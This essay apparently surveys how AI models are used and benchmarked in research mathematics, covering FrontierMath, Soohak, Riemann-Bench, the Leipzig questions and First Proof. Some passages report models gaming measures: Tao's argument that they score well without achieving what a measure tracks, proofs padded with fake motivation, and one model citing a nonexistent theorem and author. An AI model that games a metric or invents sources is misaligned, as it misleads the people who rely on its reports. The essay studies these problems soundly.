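In *Large Language Models for Mathematicians*, Frieder and colleagues advised mathematicians to work with a model rather than simply ask it for a proof, and they recommended four uses, each with a warning.

The first need was search. A model can explain a definition, find the name of a half-remembered concept or suggest references. It can also invent references, and it may recommend fashionable papers over work that few people have cited.

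A mathematician who is brainstorming can ask a model for the general idea of a proof. Frieder and colleagues expected models to produce mostly standard ideas, which would help a newcomer to a field more than an expert.

Proof-checking requires less trust in the model. A model may miss errors, especially complex ones, but a mathematician can often confirm immediately that a reported error is real. An incomplete list of suspected errors is therefore still useful, as long as it doesn't contain too many false alarms.

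The last use was collaborative writing, in which a model drafts part of a proof and improves it after feedback. The warning about this use came from an earlier study of people solving mathematical problems with three language models. Participants most often asked for definitions, general mathematical facts and proof steps, but some were wrong about whether they had solved the problem.

The advice still holds because it depends on who can check the output, not on what one model can do. Lackenby benefited from a flawed proof because he knew the area well enough to repair it. The warning about neglected papers is less clear-cut. In *What AI can do for math* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, Alice Barbora Tumpach considers models particularly good at finding related work from other communities, and wants authors to use them to correct biased citations. She also suggests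 that mathematicians run a model on their own published papers and post corrected versions, and that reviewers use one to compare the claims in a paper's introduction with the results proved in the paper. Most of her suggestions involve checking and citing, which few benchmarks cover.

### Are long proofs bound to fail?

Frieder and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason not to ask models for whole proofs. If a model has a small, independent chance of error at each word, and one wrong statement usually ruins a proof, the chance of a correct proof falls exponentially with length. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a proof of *n* steps is correct with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 100 steps, 0.37 for 1,000 and about 0.00005 for 10,000.

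The same formula shows how much small improvements in accuracy matter. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*, and get ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. Raising the accuracy from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from about 693 to about 6,931. Exponential decay therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of proofs, because a tenfold drop in the error rate allows proofs about ten times as long.

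The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. But real mistakes come in groups. If a single misunderstanding spoils ten steps in a row, an average error rate of 0.001 per step means one misunderstanding per 10,000 steps. A 1,000-step proof is then free of errors with probability about 0.90 instead of 0.37.

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate on a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list that assigned a whole number to each of many five-letter words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models did not need to plan or recall anything from training, but they had to answer without written working. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost perfect at the first step, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps.

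The error rate also rose along the way. A model's later accuracy was lower than at the start even when the researchers replaced its earlier answers with correct ones, and it fell further when they planted mistakes in those answers. Only the decline after correct answers matters for an unrevised proof, because a proof with an earlier fatal error has already failed. With that decline, even 0.37 would be too optimistic for a long calculation by models like these.

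Later "thinking" models, which developers train to write out long working before answering, did not make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. GPT-5 in its thinking mode could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response. Keeping a running total is much simpler than writing a proof, though, and all its steps are equally hard.

Some steps of a proof are more likely to be wrong than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens from the many routine ones, which are much less likely to be wrong. Suppose a proof has 20 decisive steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the routine steps are practically always right. The chance that the whole proof is right is then about 0.82, whether it has 100 steps or 10,000. That chance still falls exponentially, but with the number of decisive steps rather than the length of the proof.

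The assumption that models never revise has held up worst. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning. All the models, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, corrected some of them within the same response, though all except DeepSeek's R1 became considerably less accurate. Harnesses require models to revise. In the system Lackenby used, an agent cannot mark its report as finished until every reviewing agent approves it.

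If a review removed 95% of errors, the chance of a correct 1,000-step proof would rise from 0.37 to 0.95. This is only an illustration, because real reviewers do not miss errors at random. Zheng and colleagues saw agents revise a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer detect the flaw, though this was relatively rare. In other cases, the agents never agreed, and their reasoning became increasingly detached from reality. Errors that survive automated review are likely to be the hardest for a person to find.

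The length argument was wrong as a forecast, because by June 2026 expert referees were passing some long AI proofs of research-level results. The recommendation to involve a mathematician still makes sense, mainly because someone has to find the few errors that remain.

### Data about how mathematicians work

Frieder and colleagues moved from advising users to advising dataset builders in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, first posted in December 2024 and since revised. They defined a copilot as a general model that helps with the whole range of mathematical work and improves its user's understanding. They thought existing datasets could neither train nor test one.

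They had four main complaints about datasets in ordinary language:

- **Difficulty.** Most problems were at or below undergraduate level, and a few were so hard that they revealed little about a model's strengths. Hardly any dealt with abstraction, where one definition rests on several others.
- **Binary marking.** Most datasets marked responses only as right or wrong. The paper suggests attaching error codes, as GHOSTS does, and calculating the rating from them.
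- **Question-and-answer format.** Almost every dataset had a single textbook-like question with a single response. Mathematicians also ask for intuition, examples or alternative strategies, and continue the conversation.
- **Contamination.** To detect leaked test problems, dataset builders can keep part of a dataset hidden and compare scores on the hidden and public parts, but testing a company's model means sending it the hidden problems.

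The complaint about difficulty has aged most, because many research-level benchmarks have appeared since. The complaint about format still applies to most of them.

Frieder and colleagues wanted datasets to record workflows, the sequences of small tasks that mathematicians repeat. One example begins with a counting problem whose first answers are 1, 4 and 44. A mathematician looks these up in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and finds that they occur in path-counting problems and as products of certain Lucas numbers, relatives of the Fibonacci numbers. The mathematician must then decide which match, if any, is relevant to the original problem. A benchmark that graded only the final theorem would miss these steps.

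In another workflow, a mathematician bounds how fast the solution of a differential equation can grow. For the equation *u*′ = *u* − *u*³, the mathematician chooses a quantity to follow, such as *E* = *u*², and computes its derivative, *E*′ = 2*u*² − 2*u*⁴. This is at most 2*E*, so *E* grows no faster than *e*²ᵗ. A dataset could store the equation, the chosen quantity, its derivative, the bound and the final inequality as five linked items. Choosing *E* is the creative part, and a model that automated the other steps would let a mathematician try many choices quickly. Longer workflows are harder to store, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

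The paper also suggests collecting literature-search examples from citations of earlier results in existing proofs. *Re²Math* (2026) does something very similar. A model receives part of a proof from a research paper and must write a search query for a published theorem that would justify the next step. The query must not use the author names or other details of the stored citation. The model then chooses which search results to open.

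Published proofs also hide how their authors found them. A "motivated proof", an idea that Frieder and colleagues take from a 1949 article by George Pólya, explains where each step comes from. Suppose that *x*³ = 0, as can happen when *x* is a matrix, and that we want an inverse of 1 + *x*. An unmotivated proof announces the answer, 1 − *x* + *x*², and multiplies:

(1 + *x*)(1 − *x* + *x*²) = 1 + *x*³ = 1.

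This is correct, but the reader doesn't learn how to find the inverse. A motivated proof starts with what is available. The only known ingredients are 1 and *x*, and powers from *x*³ onwards vanish, so it is natural to try *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Multiplying by 1 + *x* gives

*a* + (*a* + *b*)*x* + (*b* + *c*)*x*².

For this to equal 1, we need *a* = 1, *a* + *b* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0, so *b* = −1 and *c* = 1. The reader can use the same method when *x*⁴ = 0.

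Frieder and colleagues asked two models of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.2, to write motivated proofs of five results. The models often produced fake motivation, in which they surrounded an unexplained step with chatty text or reached the known answer through false deductions. o1-preview was better at recognizing motivated proofs than writing them, and judged 52 out of 54 correctly. Llama 3.2 judged 33 correctly and accepted most of the unmotivated proofs. Five theorems are too few to tell us much about models in general, but the experiment shows how a benchmark for explanation could give high marks to a proof that explains nothing, if its judge associates long, friendly prose with motivation.

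The last proposal is a datasheet, a list of questions for dataset builders to answer when they publish. The questions cover whether the data contain only finished proofs or also intermediate work, who set the difficulty ratings and on what scale, and who checked the mathematics and how. A mathematician could use the answers to judge how far to trust a score.

### From solving a problem to absorbing the solution

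In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research tasks, then revises the goal of problem solving four times.

The first version of the goal is to solve as many open problems as possible. This would reward wrong solutions, which mathematicians already receive regularly by email. The second version therefore requires someone or something to verify each solution. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so the third version also requires clear communication to other mathematicians. In the fourth, the community also digests the proof, accepts it and uses it in further work. In the fifth, the result becomes part of the standard theory, with its natural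 level of generality and its best proof instead of its first one. Tao considers this slow final stage the most valuable, and points out that models learned their mathematics from the textbooks and theories it produced.

Benchmarks fit the early versions best. A correct final answer is evidence only for the first, and a valid proof satisfies the second. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, explains that verification also has limits. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but that statement may not match the original problem or may already be known. Referees can assess whether a proof communicates well. Nobody can grade the last two versions when a model submits its answer, because they depend on what other mathematicians do over the following years.

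Communication is also hard to automate because readers benefit from the traces of difficulty that human authors leave in their proofs, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" because it shows readers where to slow down. As a young mathematician, he struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and in doing so learned how Bourgain thought. A model that polishes every paragraph equally may remove these signals along with typos and clumsy phrasing. ProofRank's measures of concision and simplicity help find bloated proofs, but a model trained only to improve its scores on them could produce the smooth texts that Tao worries about.

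This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Tao quotes in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of solved problems used to be a reasonable guide to the health of mathematics, because solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, trained students and led to better theories. Tao expects AI to weaken this connection for two reasons. Models learn to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to track. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue results they can count and advertise.

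The likely result is what Tao calls "proof abundance", where proofs arrive faster than people can verify, explain, referee or absorb them. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects open problems, already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result, even a computer-verified one, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which presents AI-guided proofs about Banach spaces, similarly treats a generated proof as the start of a mathematical process.

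### Does it matter who proves the theorem?

András Juhász is an Oxford professor who co-wrote *Data for Mathematical Copilots*. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also on Proofs and Prompts, he argues that mathematics should expand public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. Without naming anyone, he criticizes those who want to reserve certain problems for humans or ban AI-assisted mathematics altogether.

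Juhász compares mathematicians who would rather solve problems themselves to cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure because they value running experiments. He argues that if the problems are important, delaying their solution harms the public, and if they are not, it is hard to explain why the public should pay for the research. He believes they are important, and mentions that partial differential equations and topological data analysis have contributed to cancer research. He also rejects the worry that solving famous problems will leave a field without direction, because most solutions lead to deeper questions.

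This is a strong argument against a ban, but the comparison with medicine is weaker as an account of what mathematicians need. A drug can cure patients who don't know how it works, while many theorems in pure mathematics are useful mainly to people who understand them. Juhász partly allows for this, because the AI result he has in mind comes with a checkable proof that people can read and generalize. Such a proof already meets the third version of Tao's goal.

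Tao does not propose a ban, so he and Juhász disagree less than their emphasis suggests. The hard case is a proof that a computer has verified but nobody can explain. Tao would not publish it, but Juhász's argument gives a reason to publish, because other people could then use the theorem and try to understand the proof. For a mathematician who agrees with Juhász, the number of open problems a model has correctly solved is already a fairly direct measure of its value. A mathematician who agrees with Tao would also want to know how much work the proofs leave for everyone else.

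## Hard problems with answers a computer can check

Mathematical research mostly produces proofs, which take a long time to grade. Many benchmark makers therefore turn research-level problems into ones with a single answer that a program can check. They often start from a theorem, add conditions until only one object satisfies them, and have the solver calculate something from it.

### From a theorem to a number

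FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of hard problems with answers a computer can check. One of its public sample problems concerns the equation *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*), where *p* is a polynomial. The points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy the equation form a curve, which always contains the line *x* = *y*. For most polynomials the rest of the curve is a single piece, but for a few it splits further. If *p*(*x*) = *x*⁵ − 5*x*³ + 5*x*, for example, the rest consists of two ellipses.

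A mathematician would want to know which polynomials behave like this, and the answer would be a theorem with a proof. In the benchmark version, the solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 whose curve has at least three pieces, not all of them lines, and then calculate *p*(19). The polynomial must also be odd, begin with *x*¹⁹, have real coefficients and contain the term −19*x*. Only one polynomial meets all these conditions.

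The polynomial *p* satisfies *p*(*x*) = *u*¹⁹ + 1/*u*¹⁹ when *x* = *u* + 1/*u*. If *y* = *v* + 1/*v*, then *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) exactly when *v*¹⁹ equals *u*¹⁹ or 1/*u*¹⁹. This means *v* is *u* or 1/*u* multiplied by one of the 19 complex numbers whose 19th power is 1. The number 1 gives the line *x* = *y*, and the other 18 form nine pairs, each of which gives an ellipse.

A short recurrence then produces the value at 19. It starts with 2 and 19, and each new term is 19 times the previous term, minus the one before that. The next terms are 359, 6,802 and 128,879, and the term for degree 19 is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

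The hard part is proving that no other polynomial of degree 19 meets the conditions, which takes some group theory. A solver who remembers this family of polynomials, or discovers it by experimenting with degrees 5 and 7, can skip the proof and still get credit.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an exact symbolic expression. A program runs the function for up to 30 seconds and awards one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. While working, the model can run its own Python code and use up to a million tokens, but it has to submit after 660,000.

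Automatic grading takes little effort and is consistent, which makes it practical to test a model on the same problem many times. The GHOSTS team graded by hand and collected one response per prompt from each model. For *Riemann-Bench*, the company Surge AI ran seven models 100 times on each of 25 problems, for 17,500 attempts in all.

Asking a model the same question many times shows how reliably it answers. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt each of 100 questions 20 times. It was right every time on 27 questions and wrong every time on 25. On the other 48, its results varied between attempts, so success on a single attempt depended partly on chance.

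When a computer checks only the final answer, the argument has no effect on the score. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed a model's solution to his own FrontierMath problem. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, he was generally favourable but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. The solution still earned the same point that a perfect proof would have. The format also limits which problems a benchmark can contain. In the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone who had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers reports that creative problems were surprisingly hard to write in that form.

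### Lucky guesses and unproved patterns

An answer is guessproof if a solver has no realistic chance of finding it without doing the work. Stump and colleagues held their contributors to roughly this standard, and assumed the guesser would get several tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) explains that random guessing scores about zero on FrontierMath because the answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated symbolic expressions.

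Some research questions have answers that are easy to guess. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a particular three-dimensional space. The solver must find how many copies of a standard four-dimensional building block are needed to make a space that contains it. The problem's contributor suggests that the three-dimensional space is the boundary of an especially simple four-dimensional piece. Two such pieces, glued along their boundary, form the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, which needs no building blocks, so the answer would be 0. Showing this takes specialist work that the contributor believed to be unpublished, but many people would try 0 first.

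A large answer prevents lucky guesses, but a solver can still reach it by spotting a pattern. Suppose the task is to count the arrangements of the numbers 1 to 20 in which no three entries, read from left to right, go smallest, largest, middle. A program can quickly count the arrangements for one to six numbers, which gives 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and 132. These match the Catalan numbers, a famous sequence whose formula gives 6,564,120,420 for 20 numbers. That answer is correct, but the solver hasn't proved that the pattern continues beyond six.

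A pattern that holds for the first few cases can still fail. Joining every pair of points on a circle with a straight line divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31, rather than 32, for six.

Models have used such shortcuts on FrontierMath. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two problems for its hardest tier that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved. He considered both solutions valid but said they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. In another case, GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Mathematicians would welcome such a find, but it means the problem tested literature search more than its author had planned.

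Models can also get a problem wrong by relying on an unproved assumption. One FrontierMath author thought that models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had needed to prove it in his own research, and when he tried, he found that the truth was more subtle. Problems like his, where the obvious pattern is false, are probably a final-answer benchmark's best protection against this kind of guessing.

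### FrontierMath from 2% to 98%

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians and vetted by other experts. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI tested six leading models with plenty of time and a Python environment, and each solved less than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, who saw some of the hardest ones, called them extremely difficult and thought they might resist AI for several years. henry (2026) reports Tao's remark in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

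The first 300 problems form three tiers. Tier 1 is comparable to olympiad or hard undergraduate problems, but solvers may need more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at the level of an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that doctoral students meet early in their research. In the summer of 2025, Epoch AI added 50 Tier 4 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author did a small research project, typically lasting weeks, and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer.

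OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original questions. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest to check whether OpenAI's models did better on the material OpenAI had seen.

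GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. However, only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 were held out, so the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 15 points, and the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage from having the solutions. The Tier 4 result is more reassuring, and GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern there, solving 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 held-out ones.

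A developer's own score can also differ from an independent one for less suspicious reasons. OpenAI ran its own early tests of o3 and o3-mini, and its results differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible explanations: a more powerful harness, more computing per problem, and a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290).

When Tier 4 appeared, models had solved only three of its problems across all attempts, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. The best score from a single model was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, beating the previous record of 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% that spring.

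In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the benchmark with a corrected version. On the new Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored about 98%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this last result as saturating the test. If the earlier holdout arrangement still applied, access to solutions can't explain this score. The revision removed only seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 held-out problems must have remained, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of them.

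By late September 2026, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. Pantone, who wrote the last one to be solved, said the model's solution was quite close to his own, whereas earlier models had found numerical shortcuts. Epoch AI had written on its website that some of these problems might resist AI for decades. Its newer collections, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, consist of unsolved problems.

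### Errors in 42% of the problems

Some of FrontierMath's problems had wrong answers in the key, and others had faulty statements. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 7% when it released the benchmark, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

More errors came to light as models improved. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and the other with a faulty statement. Five model configurations had solved the first but received no credit. A public sample problem also had a mistake in its statement. Several models correctly solved the problem as written, but the grader marked them wrong because the answer key was for the problem its author had meant to write.

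OpenAI then found more mistakes than expected during its own testing, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems, and mathematicians checked the suspicious ones. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, with 338 problems instead of 350. It had corrected or removed 147 of the original problems (42%). The Aggregate Digest (2026) gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the corrected version, which can be compared with its scores on the original.

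| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, version 1 | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, version 2 | 82.5% | 58.5% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model's score rose from about 145 correct answers to 235. The corrections changed 123 problems, so they could account for the whole increase, but some of it may have come from different settings in the two tests.

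If a fraction *e* of the answer keys are wrong, a solver who makes no mistakes scores 1 − *e*. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems had errors, so if every error was fatal, a perfect solver would have scored 57%. If fatal errors affected only a third of the 300 problems, roughly the share that the screening had flagged across the whole benchmark, a perfect solver would have scored 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the old version may therefore have been close to the highest score possible.

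Wrong answer keys also narrow the gaps between models' scores. With a ceiling of 57%, a model that could solve 90% of sound problems would score about 52%, and one that could solve 80% would score about 46%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to less than 6. A model could also gain a point by making the same mistake as the problem's author.

The errors change the meaning of an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. Its researcher Greg Burnham wanted to know what share of the Tiers 1–3 problems the models of that time could solve at least occasionally. The best score in a single run was 29%. After 32 runs, GPT-5 had solved 46% of the problems at least once, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, and the last, from 16 to 32, added only 1.5 percentage points. Burnham concluded that GPT-5 would never get past 50%.

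He then combined 127 runs of various models, which together solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that further runs of every model would raise the total to at most 70%. It set aside 10% of the problems as possibly faulty and considered the remaining 20% likely to be too hard for these models.

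The faulty problems explain much of this limit. There were 125 problems that no run had solved, and the later revision found errors in about the same number. The two groups can't have matched exactly, because some errors were probably minor. But Burnham also had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, and it solved none of them. Even a very good model would fail every time on a problem whose answer key was wrong.

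### Soohak

Three benchmarks from 2026 use the same kind of answer but collect and check their problems differently. The largest is Soohak, for which 64 mathematicians wrote 439 new problems. It began as a test for a South Korean government competition between AI developers. The organisers paid contributors between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted problem. A hard problem often took a day or more to write.

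The main part, Challenge, has 340 problems at graduate or research level. Son and colleagues gave each model three attempts per problem and averaged the results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4%, GPT-5 26.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 10.4%, and no open-weight model reached 15%. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

The open models did poorly partly because of how the organisers chose the problems. For most of the Challenge set, they accepted a problem only if several large open models, including Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120B, had failed on it. They then tested the same two models on the finished set. They did not require closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro to have failed on a problem before accepting it.

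The other 99 problems are ill-posed submissions that the organisers had rejected because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer. A model scores a point only if it explains what is wrong with the problem. This part of Soohak is the closest to research, where mathematicians can't assume that a question makes sense. FrontierMath's errors show how often even experts write questions that don't.

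The best model on the ill-posed problems, the open model GLM-5, averaged 49.5%, while Qwen3-235B averaged 2.7%. GLM-5 spotted the flaw in 73.7% of the problems in at least one of its three attempts, so it often found a flaw in one attempt that it missed in another. When Son and colleagues increased the reasoning effort and token limit of gpt-oss-120B, the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of ill-posed problems in which it spotted the flaw at least once fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

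The organisers also tested five teams of five people, who spent about four and a half hours on 79 problems, 30 of them from Challenge. The teams could use computers and search the web but not use AI. Between them they solved 50.6% of the problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8%. A team of researchers with doctorates scored lower than the best undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for contests. Son and colleagues attribute this to the short time limit and the wide range of subjects, which suit contest-trained students better than specialists.

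They estimate that at most 5% of the problems have substantive errors, because an outside organisation flagged about that share of a random sample. FrontierMath's makers initially made a similar estimate.

### Riemann-Bench

*Riemann-Bench* is much smaller and has stricter checks. Two experts solved each of its 25 problems without seeing the author's solution. Models could search the web, run code and use unlimited tokens. In April 2026, the seven models tested scored between 2% and 6%, averaged over 100 attempts per problem, where 6% is equivalent to solving 1.5 of the 25 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

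Like the polynomial problem, the published sample problem turns a theorem into a question with a numerical answer. It concerns modules, which are algebraic structures similar to vector spaces, over a ring of infinite series whose exponents can be any real number. It relies on a classification theorem, by which every module of the kind in question breaks up uniquely into basic pieces from a short list. The problem adds three conditions that rule out most combinations of pieces, and the solver must count the rest. An expert estimated that this would take 40 to 50 hours.

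Checking only the final answer can miss invalid reasoning. In one failed attempt, the model replaced the problem's definitions with a theory of "generalized scales" that did not apply, and cited a classification theorem and an author that did not exist. It then calculated 2²⁹⁹, which is far from the correct answer, so the grader marked it wrong. If the invented theorem had happened to give the right number, the grader would have marked it correct. Answers therefore need to be hard to reach by chance, even when nobody is deliberately guessing.

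The low scores are hard to compare with those on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 scored 2% on *Riemann-Bench*, while GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version, had scored 31% on Tier 4. *Riemann-Bench* may contain harder problems, but nobody outside the project can check. It also has so few problems that each one is worth four percentage points.

### Benchmarks in Leipzig

The Leipzig collection is probably the most informative of the newer ones, because its organisers tested successive models on it and published all the questions. Between April and mid-May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions, mostly during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. One question is how many arrangements of the numbers 1 to 20 avoid two particular patterns of four entries and have exactly 30 pairs in the wrong order.

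Contributors had to base their questions on publicly accessible research, though many would have preferred to use their current, unpublished work. A question's difficulty could not come from computation alone. Five models tried each question before submission, and the organisers accepted the question only if at most three of the models answered it correctly.

| Stage | Date (2026) | Models or settings | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Never solved so far |
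|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

Stump and colleagues conclude from these results that exercise-style questions based on public research have reached their limit as a test of the best models but are still informative for other models. In the last stage, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 41.

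The rise from 44 to 91 exaggerates the progress in mathematical ability. Models had no web search or code execution in the first stage, but nearly all had both in the last. These tools make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions when it could run code and 68 when it could only search the web, partly because it used up its token limit on repeated searches. The search-only run also used a slightly lower effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, and all the models in the last stage came out after that.

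The conclusion holds even without the last stage. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI trained before the questions were public, answered correctly in 79% of its attempts on 2 June and solved 88 questions at least once.

Weaker models sometimes made up for their lower ability with more attempts. No model solved four of the questions in the last stage, but weaker models had solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 attempts each. A mathematician may therefore do better to ask an older model many times than to ask the newest one once, but only if there is a way to check the answers, because most may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved 44 questions at least once in 20 attempts, but only 15% of its attempts were correct.

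Models also helped correct the questions. After the workshop, an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. During later testing, contributors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

Contributors could also chat with the models through the project's website, and 39 of the 49 did, in 483 chats with 1,067 turns in total. Stump and colleagues take this as a sign that research mathematicians want to use AI chat tools if they have access to strong models in a setting they trust. But these mathematicians had agreed to take part in an AI project and had free access, and some used the chat to work on their benchmark questions. The chats were also short, averaging just over two turns.

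### Private, public or renewed

Benchmark makers have three main ways to deal with contamination. They can keep the problems secret, publish them and accept that later scores will mean less, or keep replacing them.

FrontierMath and *Riemann-Bench* are mostly or entirely private. Secrecy is the best protection against a model memorising solutions, but whoever runs the model still sees the problems. To keep the problems secure, Epoch AI tested one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers.

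The disadvantage is that very few people can find mistakes. FrontierMath's errors went largely unnoticed for about 18 months. OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions, which raised doubts about the holdout, helped expose the faulty answer keys. A university mathematician who suspected a grading error would have had no way to check it.

Leipzig's questions are public, but the answers are not. Contributors could see one another's questions and the models' answers to them, and their discussions led to several corrections. But publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it carefully. The faulty FrontierMath sample problem belonged to a public set dated February 2025, and Epoch AI corrected it only in January 2026. Publishing questions also makes scores less trustworthy over time. Many of the Leipzig questions depend on recent papers by their contributors, and future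 models will train on those papers. Stump and colleagues expect scores to rise for this reason alone, so they treat the series of dated results, rather than any single score, as their finding.

Soohak's organisers chose to keep the problems private until they publish them in late 2026, and to test models on request in the meantime. Outsiders can therefore check the answers only after the scores have appeared and people have begun to rely on them.

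The third approach is a benchmark that grows with the research literature. RealMath and EternalMath are examples, and LemmaBench similarly draws on new preprints. New problems are unlikely to be in the training data of existing models, and the makers can publish old ones for inspection. But each new batch has to be checked from scratch, and 49 mathematicians took six weeks to produce and check 100 questions for Leipzig. Extracting problems from papers automatically takes much less work, but any mistake in a paper can then end up in the answer key. Scores from different batches are also hard to compare, since a model may do better only because the new problems are easier. To tell whether models have improved or the problems have become easier, the makers would have to run older models on every new batch.

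## Proofs graded by expert mathematicians

First Proof, a series of tests organised by mathematicians, asks AI systems to prove statements that mathematicians have proved in their own research but not yet published. Experts in each field then referee the attempts much as they would for a journal. This takes far more work than checking a numerical answer, but a right answer with a faulty argument doesn't earn full marks.

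### The first batch

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain that they had a proof of about five pages or less for each question and had kept the proofs off the internet. Most of the questions were lemmas, or steps toward larger theorems. The group posted the answers in encrypted form and published them about a week later.

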